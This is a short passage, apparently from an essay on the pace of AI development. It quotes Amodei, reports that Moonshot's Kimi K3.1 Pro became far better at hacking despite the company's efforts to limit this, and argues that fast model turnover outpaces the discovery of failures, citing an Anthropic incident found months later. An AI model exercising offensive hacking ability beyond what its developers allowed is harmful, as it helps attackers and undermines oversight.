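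Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since the summer. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking than the model before it, even though the company had tried to limit that ability. Narayanan and Kapoor think the speed of adoption matters more than the speed of such progress, but attackers don't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt AI.

The speed of AI development matters most relative to how long it takes to find and correct mistakes. Anthropic did not discover one January 2026 incident until August. If companies replace their models with much more capable ones every few months, they may still be learning from the failures of models they no longer use.
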